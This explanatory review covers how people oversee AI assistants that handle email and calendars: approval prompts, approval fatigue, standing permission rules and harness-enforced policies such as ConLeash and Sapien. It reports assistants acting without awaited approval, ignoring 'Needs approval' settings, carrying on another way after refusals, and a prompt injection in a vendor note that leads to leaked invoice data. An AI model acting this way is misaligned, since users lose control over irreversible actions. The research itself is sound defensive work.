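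In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required automatic checks, but they often chose the wrong check. In one task, the assistant's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the assistant to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Across the silent-defect tasks, participants tested a risk related to the requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the actual defect in 35. In five of those 35 cases, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

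A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the 11 later cases came from only six people. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

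This evidence all comes from programming, where errors are harder to find than in email and calendars in some ways and easier in others. Users know their own meetings better than code they have never read, so they may quickly notice that the assistant has moved the wrong one. But the participants could run the code as often as they liked before handing it over, and nobody can test an email that way before sending it. Hardly anyone will spend ten minutes checking a calendar change.

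The contrast between silent and visible errors probably does apply to these assistants. When an email bounces, the user learns that the address was wrong, but an email to the wrong colleague of the same name is delivered, and the assistant truthfully reports that it sent it. Asking "Did you do that properly?" resembles the generic checks that failed in the experiment, while asking "Which of the two project meetings did you move?" is more like the refund test.

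### Following an assistant while doing something else

A user who hands over the meeting request will probably do other work while the assistant handles it. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small status window could keep such a user informed. Thirty participants solved arithmetic problems while an assistant copied marks into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the assistant to make two wrong entries in each column of 16.

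In eight-minute sessions, participants did both jobs alone, used the assistant through an ordinary chat window, used it with an extra window of short text summaries, or used Sidekick. Sidekick's window adds a screenshot and a colour that changes from green through yellow and orange to red as failed steps accumulate. The software pauses the assistant when the colour reaches red. When users return to the assistant's task, they can watch a narrated replay of what it did.

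With Sidekick, the spreadsheets had 1.3 errors on average, compared with 2.5 for the chat window and 2.3 for the text summaries. The researchers found no significant difference in how often participants switched to the assistant, how long they watched it, or how well they did at arithmetic. The improvement in total score over the chat window was less certain and could have been due to chance.

The text summaries had no clear benefit over chat. Participants couldn't read and calculate at the same time, and one said the window's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Another participant preferred the plain chat to Sidekick because "too many things going on" in Sidekick split their attention. All three versions reduced the workload compared with doing both jobs alone, but the workload scores didn't differ significantly between them, perhaps because watching the assistant also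 took work.

There are two reasons for caution about using such a window for everyday errands. First, participants lost 12 points for each wrong entry and gained only 3 for a correct one. The researchers chose this penalty because people in pilot sessions overlooked errors when less was at stake. Second, the colour comes from another AI model, which compares screenshots before and after each step. In the study, the colour turned yellow only after more than three failures in a row, so it would have stayed green if the assistant had moved one wrong meeting and done everything else correctly.

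### Asking for more and reading less

People tend to tell researchers that they want an assistant to show them more. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports Apple's research on what people want from an assistant. The team reviewed existing assistants and discussed its findings with eight practitioners who worked on AI or user experience.

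Twenty users then tried six tasks, which involved booking a holiday rental or shopping online, by chatting with what appeared to be an assistant but was a researcher. This let the team include ambiguous requests, mistakes and risky steps without waiting for a model to produce them.

According to MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026), users wanted more intermediate steps, explanations and pauses for confirmation when they didn't know the interface, even if little was at stake. They also wanted more control when the assistant was about to buy something, change account details or contact other people. They quickly lost trust when it silently made assumptions or errors. The study reported these preferences but did not test whether the extra information helped anyone find a mistake.

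Users differ in what they do with the information an assistant shows them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used such an assistant try two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, on everyday tasks such as planning a holiday or preparing slides. Some ignored pages of progress reports and looked only at the result. Others were interested in the steps but couldn't pick out the important ones because the text moved too quickly, and one was unsure whether "clicking element" meant that something had gone wrong. Others felt overwhelmed. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that it had failed. These products date from 2025, but users will probably differ in similar ways with later ones.

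The same person can want a full trace to be available without wanting to read it. Participants in the Magentic-UI research ranked the full trace against three short displays. They put it last for preference and first for how well it would help them verify a result.

A common design shows a summary and lets the user open the detail when something looks wrong. This helps with visible errors, but a silent error gives the user no reason to open the detail. The summary therefore has to include the doubtful points, above all the choices the assistant made that the user didn't specify. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked the lists of assumptions for this reason, and some found errors through them. The amount of detail could also differ between a familiar errand and a first attempt, which would fit what Apple's participants asked for. Some choices are important enough to justify interrupting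 the user beforehand with a preview and an approval prompt, but asking about every choice would interrupt the user too often.

### A log entry for the moved meeting

For the meeting request, a useful log would combine the seven tool calls into one entry that the user could read in about half a minute:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Read | Thursday in the work calendar, where the search found two project meetings; six attendees' free times on Friday; the project note |
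| Changed | "Project meeting: budget" moved from Thursday 10:00 to Friday 14:00; one line of the project note replaced, with the old and new text |
| Told | Six attendees, by email from the user's work address, with a link to the message; the calendar service also notified them |
| Permission | Calendar and note: standing rule set on 3 November. Email: approved by the user at 9:42 |
| How to reverse it | Restore the event, which notifies the attendees again; restore the old line in the note; the email can only be followed by a correction |

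The harness can fill in almost all of this from the tool calls, the services' replies and its own permission settings. A user like Robb could see from the standing rule's date that an old "always allow" had let the action through, and change that rule. Users could also open the original call from each line to check it.

The most useful detail in the entry is that the search found two project meetings. The harness can record this without an explanation from the model, and a user who sees it knows what to check. If the model also gave a reason for choosing the budget meeting, the entry can include that reason, labelled separately as the model's account. The harness can confirm that the calendar service accepted the change, but only the user knows which meeting they meant, so a green tick for the whole errand would be a mistake.

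## When should the assistant ask first, and do people read what they approve?

When the calendar search finds two project meetings, the assistant should find out which one the user meant before it moves anything or writes to six people. An approval prompt lets the user say which. People tell researchers they want such prompts for actions like this, but in experiments they often approve requests they should have refused.

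### Asking for an email and wanting to see it first

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech tried OpenClaw on five everyday tasks, using invented documents and a test email account. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. After each task they gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. "Transparency" in the table is their rating of how well they understood, before the assistant acted, what it would do.

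| Task | Success | Trust | Supervision needed | Usefulness | Transparency | Wish for approval | Wish to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
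| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Students wanted OpenClaw to ask for approval significantly more for the email than for any other task, and they trusted it significantly less with the email than with three of the other four. Their trust score for the email was 3.10, close to the middle of the scale, so on average they didn't strongly distrust OpenClaw with it. The ratings for supervision, transparency and checking did not differ significantly between tasks.

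The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 students objected to this in their comments, and 18 wrote that they wanted a preview. They knew the message was going to a test account, so the reaction might well be stronger if it were going to a real professor.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction to work that is good but unauthorised. One student wrote that OpenClaw "did a good job with the information provided" but thought that having it send the email without a check was risky.

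A user with delegation regret understands what the assistant did and has no complaint about the quality, so only a chance to decide beforehand would have helped. This differs from dissatisfaction with a wrong result, such as an email that gives the wrong time, which a more accurate model would prevent. It also differs from automation surprise, a term from aviation research for pilots' confusion when cockpit automation does something correct but unexpected. A clearer display of what the system is doing helps with that confusion.

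Delegation regret and automation surprise are not always easy to tell apart. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder without mentioning it. Pochampally and colleagues also count this as delegation regret, but it looks more like automation surprise, because a one-line notice would probably have prevented it.

The students had asked for the email, since the task was to draft and send a message, and one student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it once it was written. The same student still wanted to review it before it was sent, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The student had authorised an email without approving its wording. A user who tells the assistant to "tell the attendees" is in the same position, since nobody can agree to wording that doesn't exist yet.

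The study is weaker as evidence of regret itself, because the students never rated how much they regretted anything. The researchers inferred regret from comments, success ratings and the wish to be asked for approval, but a person can want a prompt next time without regretting what happened this time. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, more than a point below the deadline search, so part of the drop in trust may be ordinary disappointment with the draft.

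### Do stakes matter less than reversibility?

Pochampally and colleagues argue that students withdrew trust because an action was both irreversible and visible to other people, not because of its stakes alone. Their main evidence is the contrast between the email and the assignment check. The researchers rated the check as the higher-stakes task, because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong version of graded work. Yet students rated their trust in the assistant at 3.80 for the check and their wish to approve the action at only 2.40. Both ratings differed significantly from those for the email.

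However, OpenClaw never submitted the assignment. It named the right file and looked for missing material, and the student could check its answer before doing anything. The researchers classed both tasks as irreversible, but the assistant took the irreversible step itself only in the email task, so the comparison is largely between acting and advising. A fair test of stakes would require the assistant to submit the assignment, and many students would probably have wanted to approve that too.

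The tasks also differed socially, because an awkward email, unlike a file check, affects what a professor thinks of the student. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so the email was always the second thing they saw OpenClaw do, after a harmless search. The 20 technically skilled students, all from one university, may not resemble other users.

Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge these problems and claim only that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the reaction, and the results support this. They propose varying irreversibility and visibility independently, while keeping the stakes the same, to separate their effects. The private note, calendar event and email in the meeting request already cover three of the four combinations. Permanently deleting a private note would supply the fourth, an irreversible but invisible change.

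None of the five tasks had the assistant make a change that was visible but reversible, or irreversible but invisible. Summer Yue ran to her computer to stop changes to her inbox that nobody else could see, which suggests that visibility isn't necessary. Stakes surely matter too once the assistant is the one acting. Neither a thank-you note nor a resignation letter can be recalled, but few people would want both checked equally carefully.

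### Habit, time pressure and skipped review

Programmers have more experience with approval prompts than most people, because their assistants often ask before running a command or changing a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

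The interviews help explain why. One person said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster. Another admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything." That person was talking about reviewing finished code rather than answering prompts, but the same pressure applies to both.

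Three quarters of the practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These are sensible habits, but a risky request can also be a familiar one. If an assistant asks for approval of every email, the prompt for the one bad email looks like all the others.

These respondents don't fully represent people who use Muse or dots. Almost 59% said they would never give an assistant access to email or other personal information, which users of those products have usually done already. Respondents also reported their own diligence and probably overstated it.

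Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, accept 93% of permission prompts. It also described approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the acceptance rate was 97% by August.

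A high approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence that people don't read what they approve. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reader will approve 97% of them. Claude Code's users do reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they see it before any work is done.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same commands, and the check blocked 89% of them.

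The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so real users might do better. The testers also knew they were in an evaluation, though not what was being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was comparing prompts with its own alternative, an automated check, and used the results to justify making that check the default. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, but it can't determine which project meeting the user meant.

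*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, rather than as a loss of oversight.

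This is plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with the assistant from the start. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction. Interrupting works well in programming, where a user can stop the assistant between steps and return to an earlier version of the code, but it doesn't help once an email has been sent.

Programmers seldom run into this problem. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by assistants that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The figure is approximate because Anthropic's own model classified the calls. The share will be higher for an assistant that handles correspondence, and in the meeting request, one call in seven is irreversible.

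Standing rules can also reduce prompts, but Salerno and colleagues note that participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) chose "ask" for most of the rules they set, which brought the prompts back.

### When the prompt leaves out the harm

Even a careful reader can approve something harmful if the approval prompt doesn't show what is wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of assistants damaging files. Of these, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

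Showing the user the effect of the next step isn't always enough, because the harm may come from the sequence of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the assistant to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the assistant is allowed to send files and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full rows instead of just the totals.

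Shane Mac's bank balances reached Slack in a similar way, through an ordinary kind of post to a team channel. The meeting request can fail like this without an attacker. If the assistant picks the wrong project meeting in the first step, the approval prompt for the email may show a polite, accurate message correctly addressed to that meeting's attendees.

Hossain and colleagues propose approval prompts that focus on the consequence of the whole sequence of actions. Each prompt repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. It then describes the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that description, and the prompt marks any gaps in the record.

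The information comes from a monitor outside the model. It records each tool call and keeps track of which data went into which file. When the assistant writes a new file, the monitor assumes that the file inherits the history of everything the assistant read to make it:

history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ … ∪ history(input *k*)

A new file's history includes at least the histories of all its inputs. This rule is deliberately cautious, since the assistant may not have copied anything from some of those inputs. Summary totals also inherit the history of the raw rows they come from, so the monitor has to consider how the assistant made the file as well as what it read. It then classifies the proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the record is incomplete, and the monitor doesn't treat it as permission.

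To test the prompt, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Each person made 12 decisions about email and calendar, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were legitimate and half were unsafe.

| Prompt design | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
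| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals further, from 39 of 120 to 29, but this difference is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The new design was probably faster than the log. Both took more effort than the short description, and people using them refused slightly more legitimate requests.

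For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence statement. Perhaps the statement didn't help because one sentence can't convey a chain that passes through several files.

Even with the best design, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although the conditions favoured them. They had nothing else to do, they made only 12 decisions, and on average half the requests were unsafe. Even with the plainest prompt, they refused 45% of unsafe requests, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The two studies differ in many ways, but the gap fits the idea that people stop looking for problems they rarely find.

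Participants in the study saw only correct consequence statements. A real monitor will sometimes be wrong, and a confident false statement could make users less careful than no statement at all. In a separate test without participants, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. When the harness blocked everything the monitor labelled a violation or unknown, the number of runs in which one small model carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. The number of legitimate tasks the model finished fell from 104 to 100. When records were incomplete, blocking every unknown stopped far more legitimate tasks, and only 76.7% went through. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest blocking clear violations automatically, and asking the user about uncertain cases while stating what evidence is missing.

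### A prompt for the moved meeting

"The assistant wants to send an email. Allow?" would be nearly useless for the meeting request. A better prompt might read:

> Move this meeting and email six people?
>
> You asked: "Move Thursday's project meeting to Friday, tell the attendees and update the project note."
>
> Meeting: "Project meeting: budget", from Thursday 10:00 to Friday 14:00. There is also a "Project meeting: design" on Thursday at 15:00.
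>
> Email: from your work address to the six attendees, with their names and addresses and the full text of the message.
>
> Effect: all six will get this email and a calendar notification. You can move the meeting back, but they will see that change too. You can't recall the email.
>
> Go ahead · Edit the email · Choose the other meeting · Change nothing

As with the log entry, the harness can fill in the details from the calendar's replies and show the actual draft. Once the user agrees, the harness should send exactly that version. If the model then adds a recipient or rewrites a sentence, the approval no longer applies and the harness should ask again.

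Refusing needs as much care as agreeing. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests, and the assistant then stopped asking and carried on another way. A user who refuses the email because of its tone may be happy with a new draft, but one who doesn't want the attendees to hear yet would be annoyed to see the same news in the team chat. The options "Edit the email" and "Change nothing" separate these two refusals if the harness takes "Change nothing" to rule out every way of telling the attendees.

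Of the three changes, the email most clearly justifies a prompt. An entry in the activity log is enough for a private note, but a substantial edit to a shared note might also justify a prompt.

Although the calendar change is reversible, the assistant should ask before making it, because the calendar service may notify the attendees before the user has approved or refused the email. The assistant should draft the email first and ask about both actions at once, which also avoids leaving the task half done if the user says no. It doesn't need to ask before moving an appointment that has no other attendees.

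Asking once per errand also saves attention. An assistant that makes 50 tool calls a day could handle about seven errands of this size. If it asked before each of the three changes in an errand, the user would make 21 decisions a day. At 33 seconds per decision, the time people took with the consequence-based design, that would take more than eleven minutes. One prompt per errand would take about four minutes.

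Approving seven similar prompts a day could still become a habit. When the search finds two meetings, the harness could leave both unselected and make the user pick one before the "Go ahead" button works. Claude Code often asks this kind of question. Anthropic found that its most common reason for stopping work on its own was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), well ahead of asking for approval (11%). No one has tested whether a forced choice makes people read more carefully, but they can't get past it by clicking "yes" out of habit.

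## Can users set limits in advance, and what makes the limits hold?

Users who answer seven similar prompts a day will probably want to settle some of those decisions once, with standing rules. A rule helps only if it matches what the user meant and the assistant can't bypass it. Matt Robb's "always allow" covered more than he realised. Summer Yue's order to wait for her approval matched what she wanted, but the assistant acted without waiting.

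### From a sentence to an enforced rule

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for AI assistants. In their account, the user states a limit, software turns it into a precise rule, and the system enforces the rule while the assistant works. Part of what the user meant can get lost at each stage. For example, before handing over the meeting request, the user might set this limit: "Don't email anyone outside the company without asking me."

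The limits a user can state depend on the product. Some surveyed systems accept everyday sentences, while others offer a fixed menu, a set structure for building rules or a programming language. A menu with "always", "once" and "never" for sending email has no option for "outside the company", so the user would have to choose a broader or narrower limit. A sentence can express the limit, but it may leave gaps that the user hasn't thought about. For example, a sentence that mentions only email leaves out the notification that the calendar service may send to an outside client when the meeting moves.

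Software then has to turn "outside the company" into a condition it can check, such as an address that doesn't end in the company's domain name. That test would count a colleague's private address as outside and a contractor's company address as inside. The software must also work out which tools can send email. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories, such as sending and deleting, from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed.

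Even a correct rule may not apply everywhere. A rule for the mail connection, for example, is of little use if the assistant can open the same mailbox in a browser. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that its permissions covered. In agent mode, where it operates a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

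Claude offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. It still created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, and the tool call was tagged as not requiring approval. Claude said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is harmless, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt every time, and no other setting provided that. Both companies may have changed their products since.

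Twelve of the 21 proposed systems keep the user's effort low, for instance by accepting rules written in plain sentences or predicting them from the request. Eleven write their rules in a formal notation, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. No system does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which the commercial products mostly allowed.

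### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

An instruction such as "don't act until I approve" is only part of the text the model uses to choose each tool call. Training makes the model likely to follow the instruction, but compaction can remove it, a prompt injection can contradict it, and the model can misread it.

A rule in the harness is separate from this text. When the model requests an email to an outside address, ordinary code checks the address against the rule and blocks the call, whatever reasons the model has produced for sending it and however many times it repeats the request.

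This works only for limits that a program can test. Code can check who will receive an email, but not whether the email is tactless. The user or another model has to judge that from the draft, and the model's judgement can also vary or fail. Preferences about tone or keeping Fridays free can go in the prompt because an occasional lapse does little damage, but a limit on who may receive the user's mail should be enforced in the harness.

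### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Even when the harness enforces a rule perfectly, a badly chosen rule won't protect the user well. Yan tested how people choose with 113 participants in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They all supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests, such as sending an RSVP and booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the requests: calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

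Some participants approved or denied every action. For others, a model reviewed the actions beforehand, approved eight and left ten for the participant to decide. The rest set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. Five actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

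| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions that went through | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 60.4% (148 of 245) |
| Necessary actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | At least 2.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

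(The 2.9% covers only the 11 necessary actions that "never" rules blocked, and participants may have denied others when asked.)

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved everything, by Yan's adjusted estimate (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with automatic review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the 13 seconds they saved compared with approving everything could be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people set the rules only once.

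Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. When an "ask" rule prompted people about the request to read private messages, 17 of 23 agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that was asked to approve every action.

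Part of that contrast may come from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about private messages, so those who did get them may have been less cautious to begin with. This can't explain the overall result, because the 60.4% also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment doesn't show why they approved so much.

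In the automatic review, the model left all seven unrequested actions for the participants to decide on, and they approved almost half. Asking participants about the right actions was therefore not enough to stop unrequested ones from going through.

Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never", because it postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule prompted someone about an unrequested action for which they had answered "never" before the simulation began. People approved the action in 24 of these cases. Yan suggests that when people are choosing a rule, interfaces show them which actions would later trigger prompts. After repeated approvals, an interface could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

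People avoided firm rules partly because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They were setting a general rule without knowing what would happen that day, so their caution about "never" was not unreasonable.

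Users may want actions they didn't request. Many travellers would welcome $12 insurance, and all 31 people who were asked about the call to the airport because of their rules approved it. The study also put no real money or data at risk. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar in the original sample, which had only 16 people in that group.

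### Choosing how much to allow

ConLeash, an experimental program that checks an assistant's tool calls, lets users set narrower rules of the kind Yan suggests. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is about to email a product brochure. An ordinary prompt offers "Allow" or "Always allow", and "Always allow" covers every future email with any attachment. ConLeash lets the user choose which files the assistant may attach and who may receive them. Later emails within those limits go through without a prompt, and any other email triggers a new prompt.

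Sixteen people who already used AI assistants tried both designs, completing three tasks with each. Before the study, 13 of them said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. With ConLeash, they gave lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% when only the broad version was available. As a result, 41.9% of tool calls went ahead under a permission the user had already given. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

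People seem more willing to make small commitments, which is encouraging after Yan's result. But these findings are about what people chose and liked, so they don't show that fewer harmful actions got through. The researchers were also testing their own program on a small group recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn.

Participants also wrote 48 limits in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else. ConLeash turned 45 of them into working rules. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. In separate automated tests, ConLeash couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because its rule language couldn't distinguish internal from external email domains. The limit in the meeting example would probably fail for the same reason, even though the user had stated it clearly.

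ConLeash's final check is deterministic and takes about 8 milliseconds. But a language model first has to classify the tool call, for instance by how sensitive its data is, which takes almost five seconds. If the model misclassifies the call, the harness will still enforce the rule, but based on a wrong description of the call.

### Scopes and checks on single calls

The account scope, the set of permissions that the mail or calendar provider enforces, is the firmest limit but also the crudest. A scope that permits sending mail usually permits sending it to anyone. Users may also have little choice about granting it. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, people who connect Google apps must approve every permission ChatGPT requests. A user who wants ChatGPT to read Gmail but never send from it may therefore have to rely on ChatGPT's own settings.

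A check on each tool call can be more precise because the harness has access to the call's details. It can allow emails to colleagues and block the rest, or allow edits to only one notebook. "Always allow" permits every call to a tool, whatever the details. Li and colleagues examined 50 work sessions from six developers and labelled 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had previously permitted. "Always allow" caught none of them, while ConLeash caught 278.

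Some limits can't be written as a check on a single call because they depend on information the assistant doesn't have yet. One example is "Email only the people who are coming to the meeting", since the harness doesn't have the attendee list until the calendar search returns it.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Sapien, a policy engine from Google, writes rules of this kind for each task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to allow sending money, which would let the assistant send any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the assistant to read the past week's transactions first, and then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed there.

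A language model writes the policy before the task begins, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Instructions hidden in an email can't influence this step because the model hasn't read any email yet. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy and the results of earlier calls. If the code refuses a call, it returns the reason so the assistant can try another way. Where code can't test a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can call another model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question. When the user asks for something like "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien can also leave part of the policy open and fill it in once the assistant has read the list.

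The researchers tested Sapien on two collections of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts, and Toolathlon has 108 longer ones across 32 applications. In the security test, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the assistant's model, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

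| | No policy | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo (four models) | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon (one model) | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo (four models) | 12–62 seconds | 30–62 seconds | 66–144 seconds |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon (one model) | 548 seconds | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

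Sapien made the assistant only slightly less useful. Depending on the model, the assistant completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than it did without a policy. On Toolathlon, its success rate stayed within 4% of the rate without one. Some of the additional failures were due to trivial details. In one task, the policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed "London Luxury".

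Most of the delay comes from writing the policy, which took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo and 148 on Toolathlon. The deterministic checks take less than a millisecond. A user might accept two extra minutes for a long research task running in the background, but would find an extra minute annoying when moving a meeting.

The percentages measure what the policies rule out in the worst case, not how often real attacks would fail. Models resist many attacks on their own, so an assistant with Sapien would probably do better in practice. However, the test assumes that the model writing the policy does so faithfully, and the results come from Sapien's own developers.

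Most of the remaining attacks, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on meaning, which deterministic checks can't judge. The harm was usually in what the assistant wrote. A policy can ensure that the assistant reads the right document and then sends one email to the right person, but the email may still contain something false.

Sapien also doesn't resolve ambiguous requests. If the inbox contains messages from two people named Bob, "reply to Bob" produces a policy that permits a reply to either. If Thursday has a budget meeting and a design meeting, "move Thursday's project meeting" would permit moving either one. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such ambiguity and ask the user before writing the policy.

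### Limits on where data may go

A limit on data flow applies to a message's contents, such as the bank balances that ended up in Shane Mac's company Slack. The system labels the balances as private and blocks them from any destination not cleared for private data. The label has to stay with the data when one assistant passes it to another, or the second assistant could post it freely.

Like the monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested, ConLeash can follow data through several steps. If the assistant compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, the harness blocks the email.

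The drawback is that anything the model writes after reading a private note has to be treated as private, because it might contain part of the note. In the meeting errand, the assistant sends the email before it reads the project note, so the email would go through. If it read the note first, the same email would need approval or fail, even if it said only "Friday at 14:00".

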